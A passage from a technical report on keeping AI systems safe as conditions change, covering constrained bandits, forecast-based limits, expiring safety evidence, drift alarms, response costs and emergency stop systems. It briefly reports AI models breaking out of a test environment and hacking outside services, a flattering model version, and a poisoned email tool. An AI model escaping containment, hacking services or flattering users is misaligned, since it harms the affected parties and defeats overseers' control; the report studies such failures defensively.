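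They also worked out how much a learner can guarantee when there is a single limit. In this game, if the rewarding action violates the limit half the time, the learner can guarantee 0.5 per round, half of what it could get with hindsight.

### When later safety pays for earlier harm

The benchmark in these proofs has to meet the limit only on average. That suits one of Mannor and colleagues' examples, a radio transmitter with a limit on its average power, because a transmitter that uses too much power in the morning can use less in the evening. It suits harm much less well, because later safe actions don't undo earlier harm. In the first world above, the "best" strategy exceeds the limit in every round for half the time, but still meets it on average because of its later rounds.

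The same offsetting can happen in the learner's own score. Let g be the probability of harm minus the tolerated probability, here the earlier limit of one harm in 2,000. A million rounds with no risk would bring the sum of g to −500, so an email tool could then leak about 500 messages before its total violation rose above zero.

Many researchers now measure positive violation instead, which adds up max(0, g) over the rounds, so safe rounds count as zero and cannot offset harmful ones. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) averages g over the learner's action probabilities instead of using g for the action it takes, so safe and harmful actions can still offset each other within a round. A learner that tosses a coin between an action with g = 0.5 and one with g = −0.5 has no positive violation, although it uses a forbidden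 action half the time. If the tolerated probability of a leak is 0.0005, no action can be more than 0.0005 below the limit, so the learner can choose a tool that always leaks at most about once in 2,000 rounds without adding positive violation.

A stricter benchmark, which requires the fixed strategy to be safe in every round, can remove the impossibility. It rules out action A in both worlds, so a learner that always uses B has no regret and no violation. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) credits Sinha and Vaze with nearly optimal guarantees for this benchmark. In their setting, the learner chooses from a continuous range of options and sees the whole cost and constraint functions after each round. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) reports that regret grows with √T and positive violation with √T·log T,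 but objects that the benchmark is very restrictive.

That objection matters when the set of safe actions changes. If an email tool worked safely until May and then began to leak, the benchmark excludes it from the beginning because it was not safe in every round. A learner that never used the tool would have no regret, even though it lost months of safe service. One compromise is to require a strategy to meet the limit over every window of a certain length.

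Si Salem allows the benchmark to change instead. In each round, the benchmark may use any mix of actions that meets that round's limit, and the regret depends on how much the best mix moves over time. If the best choice switches once from one action to another, this movement is 2, and the regret is on the order of √(2T), or about 1,400 in a million rounds. That is a good result for one lasting change, but tuning the algorithm to achieve it requires knowing in advance how much will change. Without that knowledge, the regret rises to about 14,000. The guarantee also requires that some mix of actions stay strictly below the limit throughout.

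The guarantee limits violation to order √T, but it allows safe rounds to offset harmful ones. The algorithm is stricter. Its penalty for violations rises with each one, falls when actions are safe and never drops below zero. Because of this floor, which works like the reset in CUSUM, a long safe period doesn't build up credit against later violations.

### Bounds that grow with the amount of change

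Learners can't cope with every possible change in the constraints, so Stradi and colleagues asked how learners' performance declines as the constraints change more. They compare the constraints in every round with a single fixed set of values, chosen to make the total difference over all actions and rounds as small as possible. They call this total corruption, or C. If the constraints never change on average, C is zero.

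They prove that, with full feedback, regret and positive violation are both of order √T + C, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the learner doesn't know C. Their algorithm excludes a mix of actions only once the data indicate that it probably exceeds the limit. This optimism about safety means that an action with little data against it stays available.

With bandit feedback, the algorithm starts by trying every action about √T times. The violation is still of the order of √T + C, but the regret rises to the order of √T + C·√T. In the proof, these forced trials help only with the regret, though they can add about 10,000 to the violation with ten actions and a million rounds. At least one action must also be strictly safe in every round. Action B in the two-world example would not qualify, because it is exactly at the limit.

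No one has shown whether the extra factor of √T is necessary. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that bandit feedback makes the problem harder, but couldn't prove it.

Suppose the boundary moves because one action's violation rises by 0.5 halfway through a million rounds and stays there. Any fixed value between the old and new levels is off by a total of 0.5 × 500,000, so C in the bounds is 250,000, while √T is only 1,000. The table compares this with shorter disturbances, leaving out constants and logarithms.

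| Change in one action | C | √T + C | √T + C·√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 0.5 for the last 500,000 rounds | 250,000 | 251,000 | about 250 million |
| Up by 0.5 for 1,000 rounds | 500 | 1,500 | 501,000 |
| Up by 0.5 for 10 rounds | 5 | 1,005 | 6,000 |

A learner can't lose more than a million in a million rounds, so the bandit regret bound for the lasting change gives no information. Neither do the other bounds for the lasting change once their constants are included. For ten actions, one constraint and 99% probability, the full-feedback bound on violation is about four million for the lasting change and about 81,000 for the disturbance of 1,000 rounds. The bandit regret bound still exceeds a million for the disturbance of 1,000 rounds, but it falls to about 120,000 for the disturbance of 10 rounds if some action always stays at least 0.5 below the limit. The learner may do much better than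 its bound, but the guarantee is useful only for brief disturbances, not for lasting changes such as an altered email tool that keeps leaking until somebody removes it.

### Restarts after a lasting change

A detector is much better suited to a lasting change. Suppose the limit on harm is 25%, and the harm rate of an action in constant use jumps from 25% to 75%, again a rise of 0.5. If a company applied the GLR-klUCB test to its records of harm with the recommended threshold, the alarm would come after about 60 uses. The violation by then would be about 30, compared with a C of 250,000. If the learner splits the record at the alarm and treats the two parts as separate problems, C is close to zero in each, and the theory of Stradi and colleagues becomes useful again. If the action were not in regular use and the learner tried it only once every 1,000 rounds, 60 observations would take 60,000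 rounds.

The proof of GLR-klUCB's guarantee for restarts requires long gaps between changes. For shifts of 0.5 with ten actions and a million rounds, the gap must be on the order of 47,000 rounds. Besson and colleagues found in simulations that the algorithm also works well when changes are closer together. A gradual rise, or an attacker who alternates between good and bad behaviour, doesn't fit the assumptions behind restarts, but the corruption bounds still apply if the total change is small.

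A global restart also erases what the learner knew about every action, so it has to try bad actions again to learn that they are bad. This matters little when choosing news articles, but a great deal when bad actions cause harm. Suppose good actions succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. Over a million rounds, the optimistic score leads the learner to try each bad action roughly eight times before largely giving up on it. With nine bad actions, the learner makes about 70 bad choices after every alarm, including false alarms. A local restart limits the relearning to the action that triggered the alarm.

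Sliding-window methods have a similar problem, even when no alarm is triggered. Once an old harm drops out of the window, the learner has no record of it and becomes more likely to repeat the action that caused it. A safety system could avoid both problems by keeping its list of dangerous actions separate from the data it erases.

### When one action affects the next

An agent's actions often change the situations it faces later, which bandit models don't account for. For example, opening a confidential file makes it possible to leak the file later. Theorists model this as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward, uses up some of a safety allowance and influences which situation comes next. The learner usually plays many episodes, such as separate tasks, and the allowance limits the expected total used within an episode.

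*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) proves bounds of order √T + C on regret and positive violation, where T is the number of episodes and C includes changes in both the rewards and the constraints. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives a method for constraints that can change arbitrarily. Its total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but it aims for only a fraction of the best possible reward. In related bandit work that Stradi and colleagues describe, that fraction is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the margin by which some strategy stays below the limit in every round. If the margin is 0.1, the learner can count on only about 9% of the best reward.

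*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) first uses a measure of violation in which safe episodes can offset harmful ones, then modifies its algorithm to obtain a guarantee without offsetting.

The limit can also be unknown. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) give the example of a self-driving car in a country with different traffic laws. Their learner receives a noisy reading of the limit at each step and averages the readings from a recent window. It can use a cautious or an optimistic estimate, and the cautious one reduces violations but also reduces reward. Regret and violation both grow roughly with √T. But the window grows with the record. If it covers the latest half of all episodes and the limit changes after episode 500,000, the average includes some old readings until episode 1,000,000. An AI agent may also get no such readings,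 because nobody tells it that a tool has become more dangerous.

The strongest guarantee is that no episode violates the constraints. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) achieves this with high probability, even when the rewards change arbitrarily. The learner starts from a strategy already known to be safe by some margin, and uses that margin to explore without violating the constraints. This works because the constraints, though random, follow a fixed probability distribution. If the email tool had been the safe starting strategy in March, the learner would still have been relying on it in June.

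## Tightening limits before a predicted change

A monitor that relies on evidence of harm can't detect a change until some harm has happened. In the earlier CUSUM example, even a well-tuned monitor needed about six harms to detect a rise in the harm rate from 0.1% to 1%. A company that can predict the rise can tighten its limits first and avoid most of those harms. For example, a company knows when its quarter ends, so it can stop an agent from emailing sales figures that day without waiting for a leak.

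Most changes aren't scheduled, so the system has to forecast them. LILAC+, a method Tomashevskiy published in May 2026, does this for systems that learn by trial and error.

### From a forecast to a limit on the next action

In the main test of LILAC+, a simulated car merges onto a highway, and the "context" that affects safety consists of the density of traffic, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the noise in the car's sensors. At each step, the method does the following:

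1. It estimates the present context.
2. It forecasts the contexts for the next H steps. In the test, it counted how often each context had followed each other one, and gave extra weight to the context staying the same.
3. It calculates the required adaptation speed, which is the distance between the present context and the one forecast for H steps ahead, divided by H.
4. It divides this by the speed at which the system can adapt, estimated from the largest recent change that the system handled without an emergency fallback. The result is the ratio ρ.
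5. It converts the remaining safety budget into a limit on the cost of the next action, where cost is a measure of harm or risk.
6. If the chosen action's estimated cost is above the limit, it substitutes an action that complies, or a fallback if there is none.

The forecast also changes specific driving rules, such as the gap the car must leave in dense traffic. The limit in step 5 is

τ = (B / N) / (1 + a·R + b·max(0, ρ − 1)),

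where B is the remaining budget, N is the number of steps left, R is the predicted risk, and a and b are weights that the designer chooses.

Suppose the budget is 10 and there are 100 steps left. With no predicted risk and enough time to adapt, each step may use up to 0.10 of the budget. If the required speed is 1.5 times the system's capacity and b is 1, the limit falls to 0.10 / 1.5, or about 0.067. An action estimated to use 0.08 was acceptable before the forecast but no longer is.

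Unused budget carries over. If the first 90 steps use none of it, the basic limit for the next step is 10 / 10 = 1, ten times the original. The total still can't exceed 10 if the cost estimates are right, but the last few steps can be much riskier than the first. As with the average limits in the previous section, safe actions at one time allow harmful ones at another.

A lower limit also doesn't help if the estimate of an action's risk is far too low. In the email example, the agent in June would still have estimated the risk of sending an invoice at 1 in 100,000. The message would have passed a limit of 0.10, 0.067 or almost any other value that allowed the agent to work at all.

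### The highway test

Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ to fixed constraints and to no constraints, under strong changes in traffic. The table gives averages over 30 runs from 10 random seeds (starting points for the simulator's random numbers). Clearance is how much room the car kept around it.

| Constraints | Steps with a violation | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
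| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
| Adaptive (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

Fixed constraints alone removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ then removed two-thirds of the rest but lowered the reward by another 8%. A stricter fixed constraint might have achieved something similar, but the test didn't include one. With LILAC+, the car kept less clearance than under fixed constraints and still had fewer violations, which is some evidence that LILAC+ did more than make the car cautious everywhere.

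The test also didn't include a version that adapted to the current context without forecasting the next one, so it doesn't show how much the forecasts helped.

A more serious limitation is that the detector read the context directly from the simulator. A deployed car would have to infer other drivers' aggressiveness from noisy sensors. The results therefore show how LILAC+ performs with information about the present that a deployed system wouldn't have.

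### Whether there is enough time to adapt

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, July 2026) removes this advantage. Tomashevskiy trained a small neural network to infer the context from recent transitions, each made up of a situation, an action and the next situation. A second network forecast the context ten steps ahead. The size of the predicted change, A, is the distance between the inferred and forecast contexts in the space the first network learned.

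The method compares A with a capacity, C, measured during training. C is a high quantile, such as the 90th percentile, of the sizes of changes after which the violation rate stayed below a tolerated level. When A exceeds C, the method tightens the limit on risky actions in proportion to A/C − 1.

This calculation leaves out the failures. If the system recovered from only 10 of 100 changes of a certain size, those 10 recoveries could still make such changes look manageable. A safer rule would use the system's recovery rate for changes of each size.

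The comparison of speeds could also be useful beyond driving. Sangfor, for example, needs 16 to 24 hours to update its safety filter. If its staff learn that a new jailbreak will become public in 10 hours and the update takes 20, they would need to update the filter twice as fast as they can. They should restrict the most dangerous requests until the update is ready, even if nobody has used the jailbreak yet.

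The experimental evidence for the July method is weaker. The table shows the share of steps with a violation, averaged over 10 seeds. The full method combines a filter on actions with a penalty that discourages risky actions during learning.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | 3,000–5,000 steps after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
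| Penalty only | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
| Filter only | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
| Full method | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

The filter alone beat the full method on two of the three measures, though their 95% confidence intervals overlap on all three. In the rows for the filter and the penalty, the average over stretches of 1,000 steps is higher than the figure for the worst stretch, which is impossible under the paper's definitions. Either the columns come from different runs or some of the numbers are wrong.

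The context also had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each period of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further changes. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the measures therefore don't describe recovery from a single change. With switching this frequent, there is also little to forecast if the simulator picks each new context at random, because the current context gives almost no information about the one ten steps later. The paper doesn't fully analyse task performance, so it is unknown how much the extra safety reduces performance.

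### A margin for wrong forecasts

The forecast constraints that Tomashevskiy proposed in September 2026 account for forecast errors. In this version, the context stays the same throughout an episode, such as one simulated drive, and can change before the next episode. The method assumes that these changes follow a pattern, so that past contexts help predict the next one.

The method forecasts a range of contexts instead of a single one. It uses recent forecasting errors to make the range wide enough to contain the true context with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It then makes a deliberately low estimate of the car's future clearance and considers many sequences of steering and braking. It keeps only the sequences that look safe across a sample of contexts from the range, and chooses the one that makes the best progress. If none looks safe, the car takes a cautious action such as braking.

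The next table shows what each part contributed when the context had a 30% chance of changing between episodes. Each figure is an average over two standard learning algorithms, with three seeds each.

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on context alone | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast without the calibrated range | 2.03% | 10.51 |
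| Forecast with the calibrated range | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Adding a forecast reduced collisions by about a quarter, and adding the calibrated range then reduced the remaining collisions by 90%. This is plausible because when the context usually stays the same and otherwise changes at random, the best single forecast is usually "no change", so most of the benefit comes from preparing for several possible contexts. The smaller reduction, from the forecast, could be due to chance, since the comparison used few seeds and has no margins of error.

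The method also reduced collisions on other road layouts, from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack. The highway results are less clear because the labels "highway" and "merge" may be swapped. The row labelled "highway" exactly matches the average of the detailed merging results, while the row labelled "merge" doesn't.

The paper proves that the car keeps a safe distance for the next n steps with probability at least

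1 − α − n·q,

where α is the probability that the true context is outside the range and q is the probability that the clearance at any given step is below the low estimate. With α = 5%, q = 1% and n = 10, the guarantee is 85%. Over 100 steps, the corresponding bound on the probability of failure is 150%, which gives no information. A designer can get a stronger guarantee by choosing much smaller values of α and q, but has to check that the predictions really are that reliable. The guarantee also doesn't cover steps at which the filter finds no safe sequence and uses the fallback.

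All three methods appear to come from Tomashevskiy, a researcher at McMaster University. The May and September papers give the same email address, and the July paper lists the same surname and department. Tomashevskiy also wrote a survey, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (2026). All three papers use the same driving simulator, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

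### Letting evidence of safety expire

A system can also tighten its limits without predicting what will happen, by treating old evidence of safety as less reliable than new evidence. TVSafeOpt, the algorithm of Li and colleagues from the first section, does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown quantity and measures the uncertainty of that estimate. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) had earlier used a Gaussian process to model safety across space and time in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*.

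Let c(x, t) be the safety margin of action x at time t, with zero or more meaning that the action is safe. The model assumes that similar actions have similar margins, and that an action's margin is similar at nearby times. A function called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades:

k = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2·ℓ_x²)) · exp(−(t − t′)² / (2·ℓ_t²)).

Here ℓ_x is the scale for differences between actions and ℓ_t is the scale for differences in time. A simple version of the algorithm permits an action only if its estimated margin minus a multiple of the uncertainty is at least zero.

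Suppose the system tests an action once and measures a margin of 1, with almost no error. Before the test, the estimate was 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The time scale is 15 steps, as in the moving-disc problem from the first section, and the algorithm subtracts two standard deviations. If r = exp(−s² / 450), then s steps after the test the lower bound is

r − 2·√(1 − r²).

After five steps, this is about 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30, so the action is still permitted. After eight steps, it is about 0.87 − 1.00 = −0.13, so the permission has expired, even though nothing harmful has happened and no alarm has sounded. If the measured margin had been 0.3, closer to the limit, the permission would have lasted only two steps.

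Testing an action again renews its permission, and testing similar actions can help renew it. TVSafeOpt tests only currently permitted actions, unlike the forced exploration in the previous section. Among those that might be best or might reveal that more actions are safe, it chooses the most uncertain one.

Somebody has to choose the expiry dates for the stored safety rules mentioned in the first section. TVSafeOpt in effect calculates such a date from how far the action was from the limit and how fast conditions can change.

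### Expiry compared with an alarm

*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) instead keeps relying on old data until a detector finds a change. Li and colleagues compared a version of this method, ETSafeOpt, with their own TVSafeOpt on the moving-disc problem. Over five runs, ETSafeOpt had 84.4% fewer violations than SafeOpt, which ignores change, and TVSafeOpt had 99.99% fewer. TVSafeOpt also covered more of the truly safe region than ETSafeOpt.

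ETSafeOpt correctly identified the starting choice as unsafe at step 30 but failed to do so at step 170. The disc moves a little at every step, and ETSafeOpt's detector is insensitive to such continuous changes. Expiry avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on detecting the change.

In the study of gas compressors, ETSafeOpt had the opposite problem. Demand, operating conditions and wear changed so much that they kept triggering the detector, and the set of permitted settings quickly became empty, so the researchers left ETSafeOpt out of that comparison. TVSafeOpt's total regret in the study was 42.1% higher than SafeOpt's, mainly because it cautiously excluded many settings that were in fact safe.

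### What the guarantee assumes

Li and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, every action TVSafeOpt permits is safe at every step. The proof requires a starting set of safe actions, limited measurement noise and a kernel that suits the problem. It also requires known limits on how much the margin can differ between similar actions, how much it can change between steps, and how complicated its overall pattern can be.

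The limit on the rate of change can keep a permission valid without new evidence. If a margin is at least 0.5 and can fall by at most 0.05 per step, the action stays permitted for nine steps. These limits are hard to estimate, so the researchers also offer the simpler version described above. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) applies a similar model to several machines and predicts one step ahead. Like the simpler version, it needs no separate limit on how much the margin differs between actions, but it still needs a limit on the complexity of the pattern.

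*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that safety methods of this type are often conservative and depend on that limit and on the right kernel. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) illustrates that the supposedly safe set can contain unsafe actions when the uncertainty bounds are invalid. In the worked example, choosing a time scale of 150 steps instead of 15 would extend the permission from seven steps to about 70. If the real conditions changed on the shorter scale, the algorithm would rely on old evidence for ten times as long as it should.

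Other guarantees also depend on slow change. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* proves that a learner can avoid violating any constraint if the constraints change only slightly between rounds. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) studies reward instead of safety, and finds that built-in forgetting prevents an algorithm from becoming permanently overconfident about an action. But the bound on the algorithm's total loss grows in proportion to time, so continued change can cause continuing loss.

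An altered email tool breaks the assumption of slow change. With a tolerated risk of 0.0005, the tool's margin is at most 0.0005 before the alteration and almost −1 after it. To cover this drop, the designer would have to allow the margin to fall by about 1 in a single step. No action would then have enough margin to be permitted, so TVSafeOpt would stop immediately. With a smaller allowance the agent could work, but the guarantee would not cover this change.

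The assumption that similar actions carry similar risks can also fail. It probably holds for two compressor settings that differ by 1%, but it did not hold for the attacker's postmark-mcp, which leaked every message even though it was nearly identical to Postmark's genuine tool.

### Which changes a company can forecast

Forecasting works best when a change has happened many times before or happens slowly enough to measure as it happens. Traffic follows daily patterns, and a car can often detect congestion ahead. Machines wear out gradually, and sensors can track their condition. Seasonal changes repeat, so last winter's records can help set this winter's limits. A forecast without a precise date can still be useful if the response is early enough, as with NIST's deadline for 1024-bit RSA keys.

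Sudden changes often come without such warning. A predictor like the one in the LILAC+ test would have forecast another clean version of postmark-mcp after the earlier clean ones. Tomashevskiy lists abrupt changes outside the predictor's experience among the ways LILAC+ can fail.

Attackers can also exploit the forecast. An attacker who knows that the limits relax in quiet periods can wait for one, much as the Paperclip attacker waited for the copied skills to become popular. An attacker could also create false signs of danger so that the company keeps tightening its limits and staff eventually turn the system off.

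Sometimes a company can predict a change but not when it will happen. Suppose a tool has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of turning harmful, and a day of harm costs 50 times as much as a day without the tool. Blocking the tool is worthwhile only when the daily risk is above 2%, so this forecast would never justify blocking it. Over three years, however, the tool has about a 67% chance of turning harmful. The company therefore has reason to check the tool's files more often, but no reason to pick any particular day to tighten the limit.

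Tightening a limit also makes it harder to learn whether the forecast was right because, as with the banned tools in the previous section, blocking an action leaves no evidence of what it would have done. An overly cautious forecaster could keep looking successful while it blocks useful work, unless the company tests the blocked actions in isolation and uses the results to correct the forecasts.

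## What should follow an alarm

An alarm reduces harm only if someone acts on it, and many organisations haven't decided who should act or how. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST, one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who is responsible for fixing the problem.

### Six possible responses

Roughly in order of cost, a company can:

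- Gather more labels: staff check more outcomes to find out whether the alarm is real. Any harm continues while they do so.
- Require human approval: the agent prepares risky actions, and a person decides whether they go ahead. In one such system, described by OpenAI, a monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.
- Narrow permissions: the agent loses its most dangerous actions and keeps the rest. For example, it can write emails but not send them.
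- Roll back: staff restore an earlier version of the model, tool or filter.
- Retrain: developers update the model with new examples.
- Stop: the agent does nothing until staff have found the cause.

This order can vary. Stopping an agent takes seconds, but the lost work may soon cost more than retraining would have.

The right response also depends on the cause. Rolling back works when the current version is the problem, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o or the altered email tool. It doesn't help against a new jailbreak that the older filter would miss too, and it can bring back flaws that an update had fixed. Retraining can teach a filter to recognise a new jailbreak, but it can't repair a tool that leaks data. Human approval fails when the person can't see the danger. For example, a clerk who approved the June invoice would not have seen the hidden copy.

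Stopping an agent ends its own harmful actions whatever the cause, so it is useful when nobody knows what went wrong. But stopping can also do harm, as when a hospital switches off a sepsis alarm and loses its correct warnings too.

### When narrowing permissions is cheapest

Suppose the monitor on an email agent gives a false alarm about once a year and detects every real change, and real changes happen about once every four years. One alarm in five is then real, so the probability q that a new alarm is real is 20%.

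The agent sends 1,000 messages an hour. A real change raises the harm rate from 0.1% to 1%, which adds nine harms an hour. If each costs $500, the extra harm, h, is $4,500 an hour. Let u be the share of this harm that staff can undo later, r the share that continues after a response, and c the response's hourly cost in lost work. The expected cost per hour is

q · h · (1 − u) · r + c.

Suppose narrowing the agent's permissions prevents 90% of the extra harm and costs $150 an hour, while stopping the agent prevents all the harm and costs $500 an hour. The table compares these choices with letting the agent continue.

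| Situation | Continue | Narrow permissions | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm has just sounded (q = 20%) | $900 | $240 | $500 |
| More checks support the alarm (q = 94%) | $4,230 | $573 | $500 |
| More checks count against it (q = 3%) | $135 | $164 | $500 |
| q = 20%, but staff can undo 90% of the harm | $90 | $159 | $500 |

Narrowing permissions is the cheapest response to an alarm. If the investigation takes eight hours, narrowing has an expected cost of $1,920, compared with $7,200 for waiting and $4,000 for stopping.

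Labeling more messages can change the decision. Suppose staff check another 500 messages sent since the suspected change, leaving out the ones that triggered the alarm. They have an 88% chance of finding at least three harms if the alarm is real, and a 1.4% chance if it is false. If they find three or more, q, the probability that the alarm is real, rises to about 94%, and stopping the agent becomes the choice with the lowest expected loss. If they find fewer, q falls to 3%, and the agent should return to normal operation. Staff can keep the agent's permissions narrow while they check.

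A higher harm per hour (h) favours stopping. If h were $100,000, for example because the agent could leak a whole customer database, stopping would cost less than narrowing whenever q was above 3.5%.

Waiting is easier to justify when the harm can be reversed, as the last row of the table shows. Staff can correct a wrong calendar entry, but they can't undo the disclosure of a password to a stranger. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats sending messages, transferring money and deleting data as irreversible, so it makes sense to remove those permissions first.

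### A controller that chooses the response

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, automate the choice for models that classify images or text. Their system, Drift2Act, repeats these steps:

1. It compares recent inputs, and the model's uncertainty about them, with a reference sample. From this it estimates the probability of each of four conditions: no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in the correct answers, or a change affecting only one subgroup.
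2. It requests the true labels of a random sample of recent cases. In the main tests, these arrived 50 steps later.
3. It calculates a "risk certificate", an upper bound on the recent error rate, by adding a margin for chance to the error rate in the sample.
4. If the bound is within the tolerated error rate, the system picks a cheap response: do nothing, recalibrate the model's confidence, adapt the model to recent inputs, or request more labels. It weighs the cost of each against its expected benefit for the likely type of drift.
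5. If the bound is above the limit, the system passes cases to a fallback, such as human review. It also schedules a rollback, or retraining if it has rolled back too recently.

In simulations of each type of drift, adapting to recent inputs helped more than twice as much when the inputs had changed as when the correct answers had. Requesting labels helped more when the correct answers had changed.

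Drift2Act's certificate requires evidence that the risk is low enough, whereas the alarm in Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking requires evidence that it is too high. When labels are late or scarce, the margin grows and Drift2Act becomes more cautious.

The main tests allowed an error rate of up to 20%. The table shows the results on tissue images from several hospitals. A violation is a step at which the error rate exceeded the limit, and recovery is the number of steps the error rate took to return to within that limit after a change.

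| Method | Violations | Recovery | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Scheduled retraining | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Drift2Act without the certificate | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

Drift2Act raised its alarm after 20 steps, compared with 22 for the alarm-only method, so almost all of its advantage came from its response to the alarm. It intervened on 10% of the steps where the error rate was already acceptable, compared with 82% for constant adaptation. On three other data streams, including product reviews, it had at most one violation, while the alarm-only method had between 41 and 63.

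Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The published price for adapting the model is one unit per step, and recovery alone took 74 steps, yet constant adaptation cost only 58 units in total. Drift2Act's total cost would cover fewer than 500 labels at 0.05 units each, although its budget allowed 3,000. The cost column may therefore use a different scale.

The certificate also needs many labels. Its margin is

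√( log(π²n² / (6δ)) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted probability of a wrong bound, which the system divides among all steps. Drift2Act requests at most 64 labels per step. Even if none of them reveals an error, the margin is at least 30 percentage points, so the system can't certify an error rate below 20% unless it pools labels from several steps.

The formula is impractical for rare harms. Certifying the earlier limit of one harm in 2,000 would take about 80 million labels, all harmless. A bound designed for rare events could certify the same limit once, with 95% confidence, after about 6,000 checks that all found no harm.

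The certificate covers an average over 1,024 steps, so it can also hide a sudden failure. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 100%, the average would stay below 20% for about 160 steps. The other monitors might react sooner, but the certificate alone wouldn't protect anyone during that time.

### Stopping a model within seconds

Partnership on AI recommends automatic monitors that watch an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or call in a person. Because no single check catches everything, Partnership on AI proposes checks before an action, during it, and across several steps. It recommends the most reliable monitoring for agents whose actions are high-stakes or irreversible, and for those with more freedom, such as persistent memory or a free choice of tools.

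OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system covers OpenAI's research jobs, such as training and evaluation, but not its public services. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output stops if the central system fails.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains how the system stops a job. A monitor sends the job's identifier to the central system, and the software that runs the model then refuses the job's next request for output. The delay in stopping the job comes from a temporary store of permissions that may be slightly out of date. OpenAI has separate emergency procedures for its public services.

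The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. An agent sending 1,000 messages an hour would send about ten more in that time, and if staff first spent half an hour deciding, it would send another 500. Stopping the job also can't recall messages already sent, just as removing the Paperclip skills couldn't recover any passwords already stolen.

According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the protection for outside developers who use its models depends on the type of request. For some types, the monitoring system can block an agent's further steps. For others it can only send an alert, so a developer could receive an alert about an agent that keeps running. The system doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks apply to them.

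A stop can also be partial. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company then paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold after that, while smaller-scale training continued.

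### What organisations monitor

The NIST report, numbered AI 800-4 and published in March 2026, divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operations: whether it provides a consistent service;
- human factors: whether its outputs are of high quality and it is transparent to people;
- security: whether attackers can exploit or misuse it;
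- compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules;
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

A system can look normal in one of these categories and faulty in another. In June, the email tool delivered every invoice on time, so it would have looked normal to anyone monitoring functionality or operations, and only a security check could have revealed the hidden copy.

Rao and colleagues also identify practical problems that make it harder to respond. Organisations often lack reliable examples of correct outputs, so staff may be unable to tell whether an alarm is real. Logs may be scattered across many machines, and communication delays can make it impossible to record what all the agents are doing at one moment. Before rolling back, staff may need to work out which version each agent was using and when.

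Drift is difficult to detect, and participants wanted agreed baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. One participant asked how monitoring changes when interventions follow it more closely. For example, if a company narrows an agent's permissions, the harm rate falls and the monitor's readings may return to normal even though the cause remains. Staff should test the blocked actions in isolation before restoring the permissions.

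### Legal duties when only the surroundings change

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. This duty applies even if the product hasn't changed, so a provider's monitoring should cover a high-risk hospital model that starts to fail because the patients have changed.

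Other articles require a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think no longer complies. An organisation using the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and must suspend use if the organisation has reason to think that following those instructions creates a serious enough risk. A change in the surroundings doesn't by itself require a new conformity assessment, the formal check before a high-risk system goes on the market.

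Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary email agent would probably not count as high-risk.

In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer of a medical device tells the US Food and Drug Administration which changes it expects to make to the device, how it will test them, and what their benefits and risks are. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

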